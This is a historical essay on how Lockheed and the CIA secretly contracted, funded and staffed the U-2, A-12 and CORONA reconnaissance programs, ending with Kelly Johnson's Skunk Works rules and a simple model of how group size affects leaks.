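# Secret crash projects run by private contractors in the early Cold War: the U-2, the A-12 and the CORONA satellite

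## Three secret programs and the organizations behind them

Between 1954 and 1972, private American companies secretly built three reconnaissance systems for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Air Force. The U-2 was a light, slow jet that photographed the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet, well above the reach of Soviet fighters of the time. The A-12, its intended successor, flew at more than three times the speed of sound. CORONA was the first photographic reconnaissance satellite, and it returned its exposed film to Earth in a capsule. Lockheed, an aircraft maker in California, led the industrial work on all three. Each was a crash program, meaning that the government gave it priority over normal procedure so that it would finish in months or a few years. How Lockheed and its suppliers guarded their work is of interest again because private companies building advanced artificial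 intelligence now hold work that rival governments would like to copy.

| Program | Approval | First flight or launch | First use | End | Official acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 | 24 November 1954 | 4 August 1955 | 4 July 1956, over the Soviet Union | 1974, for the CIA's fleet | May 1960 |
| A-12 (codename OXCART) | 1958 | April 1962 | May 1967 | 1968 | 1964, for the Air Force versions only |
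| CORONA | February 1958 | February 1959 | August 1960, first film from orbit | May 1972 | February 1995 |

In 1974 the CIA gave its remaining U-2s to the Air Force, which kept flying U-2s. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced two military aircraft related to the A-12, an interceptor and the SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft, but did not mention the CIA's A-12.

The fullest account of the U-2 and the A-12 is the CIA's own secret history, *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992). The agency later published a partly redacted edition, *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1998). The two historians had full access to CIA records but found very little paperwork on the U-2's beginnings, so the story of how the CIA came to own a spy plane relies on interviews from the 1980s, many with the men who had championed it.

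### Why Washington had no pictures

In August 1953 Philip Strong, an officer in the CIA's scientific intelligence office, told an Air Force advisory panel that the best available photographs of the Soviet interior were German ones from the Second World War. They showed only the country west of the Urals, and mostly the part west of the Volga. Other sources were little better. The Soviet government had sealed its borders against agents and secured its telephone and telegraph lines, and the prisoners and scientists returning to Germany could describe only the parts of the country they had seen.

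American crews flew along the Soviet border, and some darted inland where they found a gap in the radar coverage. One modified bomber got 450 miles into Siberia and photographed the city of Igarka. But in April 1950 Soviet fighters shot down a US Navy patrol plane over the Baltic, and from then on they attacked any aircraft that came near the border.

This ignorance was frightening because the Soviet Union might launch a surprise attack. It tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, only nine months after the first American test, and at the 1954 May Day air show in Moscow it showed a new long-range jet bomber, which NATO later named the Bison. The RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the Air Force, warned that a surprise attack might destroy 85 percent of the American strategic bomber force. Without photographs of Soviet airfields, nobody in Washington could say how many Bisons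 there were.

### The design that the Air Force turned down

Richard Leghorn, an Eastman Kodak employee who had commanded a reconnaissance group in World War II, had argued since 1946 that the United States should photograph a potential enemy before any fighting began. He expected altitude to protect the aircraft, since the best Soviet fighter struggled to reach 45,000 feet. In 1951, back in uniform for the Korean War, he proposed lightening a British-designed bomber until it could fly above 60,000 feet. The Air Force office that approved reconnaissance designs insisted that the aircraft also be fit for combat, which required armor and a heavier frame. The version that emerged in 1955 could climb no higher than 64,000 feet.

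In 1953 the Air Force asked three firms (Bell, Martin, and the Fairchild Engine and Airplane Corporation) to study high-altitude aircraft. It passed over the major manufacturers, including Lockheed, because it thought a smaller company would give the job more attention. Lockheed learned of the study when one of its managers, who had recently retired from the Air Force, visited an old colleague at the Pentagon. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, the company's best designer, then drew up an unsolicited proposal, the CL-282, and submitted it in March 1954.

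Johnson had in effect designed a glider with a jet engine. He took the fuselage of a Lockheed fighter, the F-104, and gave it the long, thin wings of a sailplane. To save weight, he designed the frame to withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity instead of the 5.33 in the military specification. He also left off the landing gear, so the aircraft would take off from a wheeled dolly and land on skis. He expected it to reach just over 70,000 feet and fly 2,000 miles.

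The civilians at Johnson's Pentagon briefing liked the idea, but the generals did not. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the Strategic Air Command (the Air Force's nuclear bomber force), walked out of another briefing after saying he had no interest in a plane without wheels or guns. On 7 June 1954 the Air Force wrote to Johnson that the design was too unusual and had only one engine, and that the service was already committed to Martin's aircraft.

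Pedlow and Welzenbach attribute the Air Force's objections to the CL-282 largely to military habit, and some did come from habit. Officers preferred two engines because one could bring the aircraft home if the other failed, but an aircraft that lost an engine deep inside the Soviet Union would have had to descend to a height where fighters could shoot it down. Other objections were sound. The Air Force's engineers doubted the General Electric engine that Johnson had picked. Major John Seaberg, who had run the comparison, said in November 1954 that the CL-282 would match its rivals if it had Pratt and Whitney's J57 instead. Lockheed eventually built the U-2 with the J57 and with wheels, both of which the CL-282 design had lacked.

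### How the CIA acquired an aircraft

The CL-282 still had supporters among the Air Force's civilian officials. The most persistent was Trevor Gardner, the Air Force Secretary's special assistant for research and development, who showed the drawings to Strong at the CIA in May 1954. Strong took the idea to Richard Bissell, a newly hired assistant to the agency's director, Allen Dulles. Bissell told him to find some good scientists to advise on it. Bissell was busy with the operation to overthrow the president of Guatemala and forgot about the plane.

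In July President Dwight Eisenhower, worried about surprise attack, authorized James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assemble a Technological Capabilities Panel of 42 experts. Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera and founder of Polaroid, led its intelligence group. He limited the group to six members because he liked committees that could fit into one taxi. When Strong showed him Johnson's drawing in August, Land telephoned James Baker, a Harvard lens designer in the group, to say he had found the plane Baker was looking for. By October the group had a plan for a complete system of aircraft, cameras and film.

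Land also wanted the CIA to run it. He and his colleagues argued that an overflight by an armed military aircraft might start a war, whereas an unarmed, unmarked plane with a civilian pilot would be less provocative. Dulles resisted because he thought of intelligence as the work of human agents and disliked taking on a military project, even one the military had rejected.

Land and Killian could bypass Dulles because their panel answered to the president. Early in November 1954 they described the system to Eisenhower, who approved its development on condition that it stay clear of the Defense Department's bureaucracy and the rivalries among the services. On 5 November Land's group wrote to Dulles, proposing to have the aircraft operating within 20 months for $22 million. Dulles gave way, and the Air Force followed once it knew the president's view. On 24 November Eisenhower approved the project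 verbally at a White House meeting.

By then Lockheed needed persuading too, because it had taken on a lot of other work. Its management sent Johnson to Washington with instructions to commit to nothing. Gardner told him that the government was in effect drafting him, and Johnson used the remark to win over his superiors. He promised a first flight by August 1955 and met the deadline. The Air Force listed the new plane as a "utility" aircraft, the U-2, because an accurate label would have revealed its purpose.

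Eisenhower approved the other two programs in 1958, starting with CORONA in February. *The U-2, OXCART, and the SR-71* (Richelson, 2002) explains that he approved the CIA's plans for a successor to the U-2 later that year because he knew that the U-2 could not fly over the Soviet Union unharmed for much longer and had no guarantee that satellites would work. Lockheed beat another aircraft maker, Convair, for the contract to build the successor, the A-12. CORONA did work, and partly for that reason the A-12 never flew over the Soviet Union.

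### Bissell's staff and the Air Force

Dulles put Bissell in charge of the U-2 two days after the president's decision. Bissell was an economist who had taught at Yale and MIT and helped run the Marshall Plan, and had been at the CIA for less than a year. When he asked which agency would run the project, Dulles replied that nobody had clearly decided.

Bissell built a staff that could work without the rest of the CIA. It had its own people for contracts, finance, supply, communications and security, and from May 1955 its own offices on one floor of a small brick building in Washington. Herbert Miller, who came from the agency's nuclear intelligence division, was executive officer. James Cunningham, a former Marine pilot, handled administration and stayed for ten years. Bissell reported formally to Dulles, but Dulles's deputy, the Air Force general Charles Cabell, followed the work from day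 to day.

The Air Force wanted the Strategic Air Command to take over once the U-2s were ready. Eisenhower had to settle the matter, and he regarded a flight over the Soviet Union by men in uniform as legally an act of war. Under an August 1955 agreement, the CIA took responsibility for security, contracts, cameras, film processing and foreign bases. The Air Force selected and trained the pilots, plotted the missions and supplied weather forecasts and operational support. Colonel Osmond Ritland of the Air Force became Bissell's deputy, and the two worked together again on CORONA. Bissell later said that the Air Force had held "49 percent of the common stock" in the U-2, so calling any of these programs simply the CIA's would be misleading. In September 1961 the government created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to coordinate the development and operation of all such aircraft and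 satellites.

### Lockheed and the other firms

Lockheed did the work in two separate places. The Advanced Development Projects group in Burbank, under Johnson, built the U-2 and the A-12. Its nickname, the Skunk Works, came from the "Skonk Works", a factory in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*. The company's Missile Systems Division in northern California handled CORONA. That division was already developing WS-117L, the Air Force satellite program that the CIA and the Air Force split CORONA off from. The two groups had different managers and engineers, so the Skunk Works' record with aircraft is weak evidence about how Lockheed ran a satellite program.

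According to the NRO's *Corona Pioneers*, Lockheed made the upper-stage vehicle that carried CORONA into space and fitted together all the firms' contributions. According to the CIA's *Corona Program History Volume V System Integration*, Lockheed managed the facility where they were fitted together, and government staff worked there permanently beside crews from General Electric, Itek and Fairchild.

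Pratt and Whitney, in Connecticut, made the engines for both the U-2 and the A-12. Its J57 was already in production for Air Force bombers, tankers and fighters, so the Air Force could divert engines to the U-2 without a separate contract that might have attracted attention.

Cameras were the harder problem. A standard aerial camera of the early 1950s could resolve objects 20 to 25 feet across from 33,000 feet, and the U-2 had to photograph objects smaller than 10 feet from twice that height. Hycon, of Pasadena, held the camera contract. It first modified an existing Air Force camera, then built a new one, designed by Baker, that photographed from horizon to horizon through a single lens. Perkin-Elmer, a Connecticut optics firm, worked under Hycon on the lenses and on making the first cameras less bulky. Eastman Kodak developed thin, light film for the aircraft and, for CORONA, film that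 would not stick or crack in space.

General Electric designed and built the capsule that returned the CORONA satellite's film, which people on the program called the "bucket". The NRO credits the camera's design to Itek, a young Massachusetts company. According to *Corona Comes in From the Cold* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Fairchild Camera and Instrument Corporation built the earliest cameras and Itek took over later. The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns design and the other manufacture. This Fairchild was a different company from the aircraft maker that had competed with Lockheed in 1953.

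Many of the people behind these firms already knew one another. Leghorn, whose high-altitude bomber the Air Force had made heavier, left the service and co-founded Itek in 1957. Gardner had run Hycon before he came to Washington. Richard Perkin of Perkin-Elmer had served with Land and Baker on an Air Force study of reconnaissance in 1952, and he joined some of the meetings of Land's group in 1954. Baker set up his own small company for the lens work to keep it separate from his Harvard job and his seats on government panels. Such overlaps would raise questions about conflicts of interest today. They also let the CIA find many of its suppliers without advertising, among people who had handled government secrets for years.

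### Four terms

The government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, in rising order of the damage that its release would do. A clearance is the government's judgment, after a background check, that a person may see information up to one of those levels.

A compartment is a named body of secret information that only people on an approved list may see, whatever clearance others hold. In 1954, this kind of limit kept Baker from telling the Air Force reconnaissance panel he chaired about a secret flight over the Soviet missile range at Kapustin Yar. British officers had told him about the flight, but the panel's members did not have access to that information.

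Cover is a false but plausible identity or explanation for something that outsiders are bound to notice. Lieutenant Colonel Leo Geary arranged the Defense Department's support for the CIA's aircraft from 1955 to 1966. His cover was a project officer's title in the office of the Air Force Inspector General.

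## Covert contracts: private firms with one hidden customer

Under a covert contract, most people in the firm and the government do not know who the customer is, or do not know what the work is for. The CIA bought the U-2 this way, and later the cameras and film capsules for CORONA.

An ordinary classified contract hides much less than a covert one. The CIA's *Corona Program History Volume II Governmental Activities* (1976) describes how the Air Force bought its own reconnaissance satellite, WS-117L. In 1955 the Air Force asked a small group of companies for design studies. Bell Telephone declined, while RCA, Martin and Lockheed competed. In October 1956 Lockheed became the prime contractor, the firm that holds the main government contract and hires subcontractors. The designs were secret, but all of those companies knew that the Air Force wanted a satellite.

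A covert contract also leaves the factory in private hands. Lockheed built the U-2 in Burbank, in a closed workshop it had first set up to develop a jet fighter. By contrast, in the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, the government owned the main plants and paid companies to run them.

The aircraft belonged to the government. In one contract with Lockheed, the CIA (1959) took title to whatever the company bought or made for the work. Seven years later the agency hired Lockheed to fit a different engine to ten older U-2s, and the CIA's *Letter to Lockheed Aircraft Corporation from (Sanitized)* lists the planes as "government-owned". The CIA also had primary responsibility for all security on the project, under an agreement that Bissell signed with the Air Force and the Navy on 29 April 1955. As a result, Lockheed, though still a private company, could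 not sell a U-2 to another customer or decide who might learn that the aircraft existed.

### How the CIA could pay in secret

On 3 December 1954, nine days after Eisenhower approved the U-2, Bissell met Air Force officials at the Pentagon. They spent much of the meeting discussing how to divert engines to the project. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, Bissell then asked who was going to pay Lockheed for the airframes, and nobody answered. Everyone looked at him, because they all expected the CIA to find the money. He said he would see what he could do.

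Public Law 110, which Congress passed in June 1949, let the CIA pay contractors secretly. It made the agency's director the only government employee who could commit federal money without vouchers, the papers that normally show what a payment was for. He certified the spending himself. The law also let the agency negotiate with a single firm. In the record of a later change to a Lockheed contract, CIA officials explained that they used this second power because they could not publicly disclose the nature of the program and so could not advertise for bids.

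The money came from the agency's Contingency Reserve Fund. Dulles could spend it on covert work only after the president and the budget director approved, so at least two people outside the CIA had to know that the agency wanted a large sum. Eisenhower approved in mid-December.

The CIA kept records of unvouchered spending but split them between offices. In December 1956 Dulles approved a procedure under which the agency's Finance Division collected all covert payments made by Treasury check in a separate account, and the director certified them in batches. The Finance Division did not need to know what it was paying for. When the project's staff asked for a check in August 1959, they supplied the company's name, the amount and the contract number, and kept the remaining papers in their own comptroller's office, according to the memorandum in the CIA's *Disbursement by Treasury Check* (1959).

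### The U-2 contract, step by step

Johnson began work without a contract. Between 29 November and 3 December 1954 he pulled engineers off other Lockheed projects, and he could not tell their supervisors why. Lockheed was taking a risk, since the government had not yet worked out who would pay.

The CIA gave Lockheed a letter contract on 22 December, under the codename Project OARFISH. A letter contract is a short provisional agreement that lets a firm start work while the two sides settle the full terms. It reduced Lockheed's risk but left the price open.

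The CIA offered performance specifications, which set out what the aircraft had to do and left the method to the designer, whereas the Air Force normally wrote technical specifications, which told a manufacturer in detail how to build an aircraft. Johnson agreed that the change would save a lot of money. The usual military rules, for example, would have required a heavier frame than the one he had designed.

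The price took longer to settle. In May 1954, Lockheed had offered the Air Force 20 aircraft with General Electric engines. It now proposed 20 airframes, a two-seat trainer and spare parts, with the Air Force supplying the engines. Lawrence Houston, the CIA's general counsel, replied that the agency could not spend all its money on airframes because it also had to buy cameras and life-support equipment for the pilots.

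The CIA and Lockheed agreed on a fixed price, with a review three-quarters of the way through to see whether Lockheed's costs would exceed it. *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51* (Richelson, 2013) gives the price as $22.5 million, which the CIA had blacked out of earlier releases. The CIA was committing more for the airframes alone than the $22 million that Land's group had estimated in November for the whole operation.

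Negotiation of this kind protects both sides when nobody has built the product before. If the price is fixed, a careful firm adds a large margin for surprises. If the government repays whatever the firm spends, the firm has little reason to economize. A later U-2 contract, in CIA's *Negotiated Contract Contract No. SC-57*, had a clause for revising the price during the work. Lockheed had to file a statement of its costs, the CIA could audit the company's books at any reasonable time, and the two sides then had to negotiate a revised price for the entire contract.

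By February 1955 Lockheed needed cash to keep the work moving, but the formal contract was still unsigned. On 21 February Bissell wrote a check for $1.25 million on an agency account and mailed it to Johnson's home. This presumably kept it out of Lockheed's mail room and accounting department, where a payment that size would have raised questions.

Four days later the project staff sent Dulles the full contract. In the covering memorandum (CIA, 1955), they assured him that they had made no major changes to the specifications, delivery schedule or price since he approved the letter contract. An attached brochure described the aircraft and summarized its performance on a single page. The parties signed contract SP-1913 on 2 March. Lockheed was to deliver the first U-2 in July 1955 and the last in November 1956.

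The three-quarter review proved unnecessary. Lockheed delivered the 20 aircraft on time, and the final bill was $18,977,597, or about $949,000 per aircraft. This was some $3.5 million below the agreed price and included a profit of $1.9 million, about 10 percent of the total.

Richelson calls this a miracle by the standards of modern defense contracting, and the result was unusually good. But the price excluded the engines, which the Air Force supplied, and the cameras, which the CIA bought from Hycon. It also helped that Johnson had started from the fuselage of an existing fighter. Pedlow and Welzenbach claimed that only the wings and tail were unique. Chris Pocock, a British historian of the U-2 whose notes Richelson published, agreed that the aircraft was a bargain but questioned their claim, because changing the engine meant reshaping the rear of the fuselage.

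### Purchases that attracted no attention

Lockheed was one of many suppliers, and an outsider could learn something from each order for an unusual part. The CIA's simplest way to prevent this was to avoid placing a new order. The largest example was the J57 engines, which the Air Force diverted from its own orders.

The same method worked for CORONA's film. In June 1958 the project arranged for Eastman Kodak to supply Itek with special film for testing the satellite camera. It wrote no new contract because Eastman's existing CIA contracts for developing the U-2's film had enough money left to cover the small amount of satellite work.

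Itek held more than 1,000 items of government equipment from a canceled Air Force photographic project. The CORONA staff arranged through the Air Force's supply command for Itek to keep whatever would help with the new camera. Anyone checking the equipment would have traced it to a real Air Force project.

The CIA took the same care with payments, and people from its Office of Security often delivered suppliers' checks by hand. On 1 February 1956 one of them gave the treasurer of Baird Associates, the firm that built the U-2's periscope, a Treasury check made out to the company, according to CIA's *Project AQUATONE (Sanitized) #45621* (1956). CIA's *Project AQUATONE (Sanitized) #118458* (1956) records that another security officer delivered a check for $15,528.30 to a different supplier that June. Since the Treasury paid bills for the whole government, a bank clerk who saw such a check would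 probably have learned only that the firm had done some government work. The hand delivery of a check as small as the June one suggests that the CIA worried as much about the pattern of payments as about their size.

Sometimes the agency decided that security measures would attract attention. While James Baker was designing lenses for the U-2, he was also working on classified lenses for the Air Force and unclassified ones for the Smithsonian Institution. Herbert Miller of Bissell's staff told him to do the U-2 work in the open and leave the documents unclassified. Drawings of lenses on a lens designer's desk did not arouse suspicion, and Miller expected the work to go faster without special precautions. Pedlow and Welzenbach judge the approach very successful.

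### Paying for CORONA

The CIA's contracting powers were one reason the White House brought it into the satellite program. The U-2 had one main source of money, but CORONA had several. The CIA would pay for the cameras and capsules out of its reserve. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Defense Department had created in February 1958 to manage its space research, would pay for the rockets. Bissell's plan of April 1958 gave no figure for launching and tracking, because the military would do both with its existing people and equipment and charge the cost to other programs.

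Bissell also hid the project from the CIA's own accountants. Opening a new account would have meant explaining it to the agency's comptroller, so Bissell's staff booked CORONA's costs under the U-2's accounts. They marked each CORONA charge so that their own comptroller could separate the costs and report them to Bissell. Dulles, however, told the agency's audit staff to be ready to examine the project's records.

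Lockheed accepted the main contract on 29 April 1958. The official who signed for the government used an alias. The contract took effect retroactively from 15 March, when the Air Force had cut off the earlier satellite contract that CORONA replaced, so Lockheed could charge for the weeks in between. On 29 April the project also approved a letter subcontract between Lockheed and Itek for the camera, and a week later Itek hired Fairchild to help design and build it.

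The audits continued under these arrangements. In 1955 the CIA had arranged for Air Force auditors to check the U-2 contracts securely, and it did the same for CORONA. One of the auditors, W. H. Gross, examined Itek's plans for looking after government equipment because the company was new and had little experience. He found the plans generally adequate and recommended a later check that Itek was following them. Using an Air Force auditor made sense because he already inspected defense contractors, so his visit would have looked normal.

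CORONA's costs rose in a way the U-2's had not. Itek delivered cameras late and overspent. In May 1959 the project approved money for an improved camera, but the first did not arrive for testing until June 1960. General Electric had to make a capsule light enough for the available rocket, and early on it rejected two-thirds of some of the parts it made. According to the CIA history, the company had not fully appreciated the difficulties when it gave its optimistic quotations. Both firms were attempting something nobody had done before, whereas the U-2 had used a proven engine and a familiar kind of airframe.

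The type of contract probably mattered too. General Electric's contract and a later Lockheed contract paid the company's costs plus a fixed fee, so the government bore the overruns. Itek and General Electric worked as Lockheed's subcontractors until 1961, when Bissell and Joseph Charyk, soon to be the first director of the NRO, changed the structure to bring costs down. For the next camera system, the project's own contracts staff dealt separately with each of the three companies and monitored their spending.

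### Bissell's complaint

The divided funding caused trouble within months. Bissell had assumed that his project could use rockets the Air Force had already ordered for WS-117L, at no extra cost to the project. But when the White House approved CORONA, it ruled that the Air Force should not pay for the development or the hardware, which left ARPA to find the money. In June 1958 Bissell warned ARPA's director that he would have to review the project's finances if ARPA could not pay.

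The cover story made the program more expensive. CORONA's public purpose was scientific research, so the plan included a few launches carrying animals and other biological specimens. Their cost drew the attention of the Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that reviewed federal spending. In August its director and senior officials met Bissell and told him to rewrite the plan to explain why the estimates had changed. The bureau accepted the new version after the project's staff promised that the Air Force's missile division would pay for the biological flights.

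That autumn the main contract ran over its estimate. For security reasons, the project had also moved some of Lockheed's costs from an overt contract with ARPA and the Air Force to the covert CIA one, and it needed Defense Department money to pay them. A budget official then asked Bissell to guarantee that CORONA and the Air Force's other satellite program together would stay below a set limit. Bissell was responsible only for CORONA and did not control either program's budget. In his record of the negotiations he wrote that he would "never again assume any responsibility for the success of a major program" unless he had reasonable control of its money, through either CIA funds or a firm agreement with the Defense Department.

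His worry was justified. ARPA soon decided to cancel four of CORONA's twelve planned flights, along with two of the three biological flights, to pay for an Air Force program. Bissell persuaded Dulles to object. Dulles conceded that the Defense Department was paying for most of CORONA and that the cut might be wise, but he asked for a meeting before it became final. A three-month review found that the Air Force's own satellite was running late, so the White House approved eight more CORONA launches for 1960.

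### What only the state supplied

Lockheed proposed, designed and built the U-2, and helped maintain it. CIA's *Amendment No. 2 Contract No. SC-56 with Lockheed Aircraft Corporation* describes a separate contract that sent Lockheed crew chiefs and mechanics overseas. Contract employees were the largest group in the project's 1955 staffing plan. They included five Lockheed maintenance workers for each aircraft, technicians from other firms and the pilots. The CIA and Air Force project headquarters had only 25 people. Based on these numbers, the U-2 could fairly be called a private operation.

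But private firms could not have run either program alone, because they depended on things that only the government could provide:

| | U-2 | CORONA |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Eisenhower's approval of the program and of flights over the Soviet Union | Eisenhower's approval of the program |
| Money | CIA reserve fund | CIA reserve fund, ARPA and other Defense Department money |
| Power | J57 engines from Air Force orders | Thor rockets that Douglas had built for the Air Force |
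| Site | Remote test base at Groom Lake, Nevada, and bases abroad | Air Force launch base in California |
| Operations | Pilot training, mission plotting and weather forecasts from the Air Force | Tracking, and an Air Force squadron in Hawaii to catch the capsules, with help from the Navy |

Private companies had also made the engines and rockets in this table. The government contributed priority access to them. Lockheed could have ordered J57s from Pratt and Whitney like any other customer, but it could not have taken engines meant for the Air Force's bombers, and an order in its own name might have led someone to ask what the engines were for.

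The government also supervised the technical work. CORONA's contract gave several agencies joint responsibility for technical direction and named an Air Force officer as the firms' daily contact, with authority to make minor decisions on the spot. Bissell kept control through monthly meetings with the suppliers. From June 1959 a CIA liaison officer worked at Lockheed's CORONA plant. Lockheed had considerable freedom in how it met its targets, but it did not choose them, and the government could stop the work at any time by cutting off funding.

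### Speed and scrutiny

The clearest gain from covert contracting was time. On 16 March 1955, two weeks after the CIA signed the U-2 contract, the Air Force issued its formal requirement for a reconnaissance satellite. Lockheed won the prime contract nineteen months later, after a competition. By then, U-2s had flown over the Soviet Union. Secrecy explains only part of the difference, since the satellite was a harder problem, but the CIA had also skipped the steps that took the Air Force so long.

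Covert contracting is harder to credit for the U-2's low price, because Bissell's staff ran CORONA with the same legal powers and many of the same methods, and its suppliers went over budget. The U-2's good result owed at least as much to a mature engine, an adapted fuselage and a price that Lockheed had agreed to in advance.

The drawback of this arrangement was that few people could check it. The Budget Bureau questioned CORONA's estimates closely enough to make Bissell rewrite his plan, and government auditors examined the contracts, so Richelson goes a little too far in describing unvouchered money as virtually free of external oversight or accounting. But these officials all worked for the executive branch, and most saw only part of a program. No rival company could offer a lower price for the U-2 contract. The public learned what Lockheed had charged only in 2013, after Richelson had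 pursued a Freedom of Information Act request for eight years. The CIA blacked out most of the sums in the CORONA history it released in 2004.

In April 1963, a new agreement ended Congress's direct appropriations to the CIA for reconnaissance and gave the Defense Department control of the budget. The NRO now held the money for the U-2, the A-12 and CORONA, and the CIA had to submit its plans for them to a committee on which the Deputy Secretary of Defense had one of three votes. The CIA kept its role in covert purchasing, but it could no longer start a program of this size on its director's signature alone.

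## Small teams and short schedules: the Skunk Works method

Ben Rich worked under Johnson from the 1950s and later succeeded him as head of the Skunk Works. His memoir *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson* gives Johnson's credo as "Be quick, be quiet, be on time." The covert contract had already spared Lockheed a competition and much of the usual government review. Johnson also kept his own group small, which explains some of the speed of the work. Admirers credit the group's size for the secrecy too, but it explains much less of that, because the engineers in Burbank were a small part of the workforce behind each program.

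### How the workshop ran

Johnson put his engineers and draftsmen no more than 50 feet from the assembly line. When the mechanics ran into trouble, the engineers gathered them around the drafting tables to work out a fix, usually within hours. Nobody cared much about neatly typed memoranda, according to Pedlow and Welzenbach. An engineer penciled the change on the drawing and the shop carried it out. In a large aircraft company, a changed drawing typically needed several departments' approval before anyone could cut metal.

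Johnson had wanted to work this way since before the CIA existed. Good Science Project's *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* (2024), which draws mainly on the memoirs of Johnson and Rich, describes how he pestered Lockheed's managers for a department where designers could deal directly with the shop. He got it in 1943, when the Army wanted a jet fighter, the XP-80, in 180 days. Lockheed was building about 28 aircraft a day for the war and had no staff or space to spare. Johnson recruited 22 engineers he had worked with before, bought out a small machine shop for its tools and put up a circus tent beside the wind tunnel. He also gave the group its own purchasing department so it did not have to wait for the main plant.

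The best figures on the effect of Johnson's methods come from his work on the Agena-D, a new version of the upper stage that carried CORONA into orbit. They are his own figures, and he was not a neutral source. Lockheed's missile division in northern California was developing the Agena-D, and the company sent Johnson to rescue the project. He found 1,206 people working in quality control alone on a vehicle that was 13.6 percent reliable. One supplier, Baird, had 35 people building an instrument while Lockheed had 40 inspecting, coordinating and reporting on it. Johnson cut quality control to 69 people and returned responsibility for parts to the firms that made them. The engineers produced 350 drawings instead of the planned 3,900 and finished in nine months instead of the scheduled 18.

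Johnson expected the customer to work the same way. On a good Air Force project, he could telephone the head of a small office at Wright Field in Ohio and have a decision the same morning. For the U-2 his counterpart was Bissell, who needed Dulles's approval only for spending above a set limit. Johnson wrote that the CIA and the Air Force together never had more than six representatives on the U-2 and SR-71 programs. He also tried to have Lockheed's Cheyenne helicopter program run on his principles, but the Army had 145 people assigned to it when the helicopter was canceled.

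Suppliers could also go straight to Johnson. In January 1955 James Baker, who was designing a very long lens for the U-2, flew to California to ask him for six more inches of space in the camera bay. "I'd sell my grandmother for six more inches!" Johnson replied. Baker went home and shortened the lens.

### The rules that limited who knew

Johnson wrote down his practices as 14 rules. Most concern cost and authority, but several also affected how many people knew about a project and how much paperwork it produced.

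Johnson's best-known rule limits headcount. In the version reproduced in *Kelly Johnson's Skunk Work Rules*, a post on an aviation forum, he wanted to restrict the number of people with any connection to a project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10 and 25 percent of the normal number. He applied this to the government as well as the contractor, and required each to have a small project office. Otherwise, a secret kept by 80 people in Burbank could still have reached hundreds of people at the Pentagon.

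Johnson used pay to reinforce the headcount rule. Most companies paid managers more for supervising more people, which gave them a reason to keep adding staff. He told Rich that he gave raises "to the guy who supervises least". Whether or not this improved efficiency, it removed one reason to bring more people into the secret.

He also required strict security controls on outsiders' access to the project and its staff. These kept out spies, as well as Lockheed executives and inspectors from other government offices, whose questions would have taken up the engineers' time.

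Two further rules reduced the paper trail, which left fewer documents to store and carry securely. Johnson wanted as few reports as possible but a thorough record of important work, and he wanted daily contact with the customer so that neither side had to write many letters.

Johnson's rule about funding also had some bearing on secrecy. *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works*, a copy of the list on the website of the arts network FoAM, includes his demand that the government pay on time so that the contractor would not have to keep going to the bank. Borrowing for a covert project would have meant explaining it to a lender, which Bissell's check to Johnson's home in February 1955 avoided.

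Johnson wanted his whole workforce involved at each stage to keep up morale, and he expected designers, mechanics and buyers to know one another's problems. This made the group quick, but it also meant that a disloyal engineer in Burbank could have told the Soviet Union far more than someone making one part at a supplier.

### How many people

Johnson started the U-2 with 24 engineers besides himself, and the project staff eventually grew to 81. They worked 45 hours a week at first but soon 65, which gave him 44 percent more hours from each person without his having to tell anyone else about the project.

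The A-12 group was also small at first. In the spring of 1959, while Lockheed was still competing with Convair for the work, the group had 50 people and had begun building a full-scale model. Rich later wrote that the design group for the Blackbird family, which includes the A-12 and the SR-71, had 75 people. The three he led, "almost an empire" by Skunk Works standards, worked on the system that controlled the air entering the engines.

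The 75 were designers, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people worked on the aircraft at its peak. Lockheed could not use normal assembly-line methods for the A-12, and titanium broke the usual tools, so machinists and assemblers must have outnumbered the designers many times over.

### Few people, few leaks

A simple formula expresses the argument that small teams keep secrets better. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of leaking it in any one year, independent of other people and other years. Each person then gets through a year without leaking with probability 1 − p, so the probability that N people keep the secret for t years is (1 − p)^(N·t).

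If p = 0.0005, or one leak per 2,000 person-years, and t = 5 years, the chance that a group of 100 people has no leak is 0.9995 to the power of 500, or about 78 percent. For 2,000 people the exponent is 10,000 and the chance falls below 1 percent. It is 50 percent for about 277 people.

The value of p in this example is invented. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to estimate it from real cases. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cancer cure would have come out quickly, and for that he needed a leak rate. He took three secrets that insiders had exposed:

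| Secret | People (upper estimate) | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Withholding of syphilis treatment at Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Faulty forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

He assumed that each secret had reached a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out, and worked backward to p. His formula differs slightly from the one above because he used the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year as the expected number of leaks per year, so that number can never exceed one. The two versions agree for small groups, but for 2,000 people with p = 0.0005 over five years, his gives about a 4 percent chance of no leak instead of 0.7 percent.

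The choice of p matters far more than the choice of formula. The simple formula gives these chances of keeping a secret for five years:

| Yearly p | 100 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 (the example above) | 78% | 0.7% |
| 0.000245 (Grimes's highest) | 88% | 9% |
| 0.0000041 (Grimes's lowest) | 99.8% | 96% |

Johnson's "vicious" restriction would have mattered a great deal with Grimes's highest value but hardly at all with his lowest, because even 2,000 people would then probably keep the secret. Grimes thought secrets last because few people hold them, not because the holders are unusually discreet. This judgment favors Johnson, but Grimes's three cases do not establish it.

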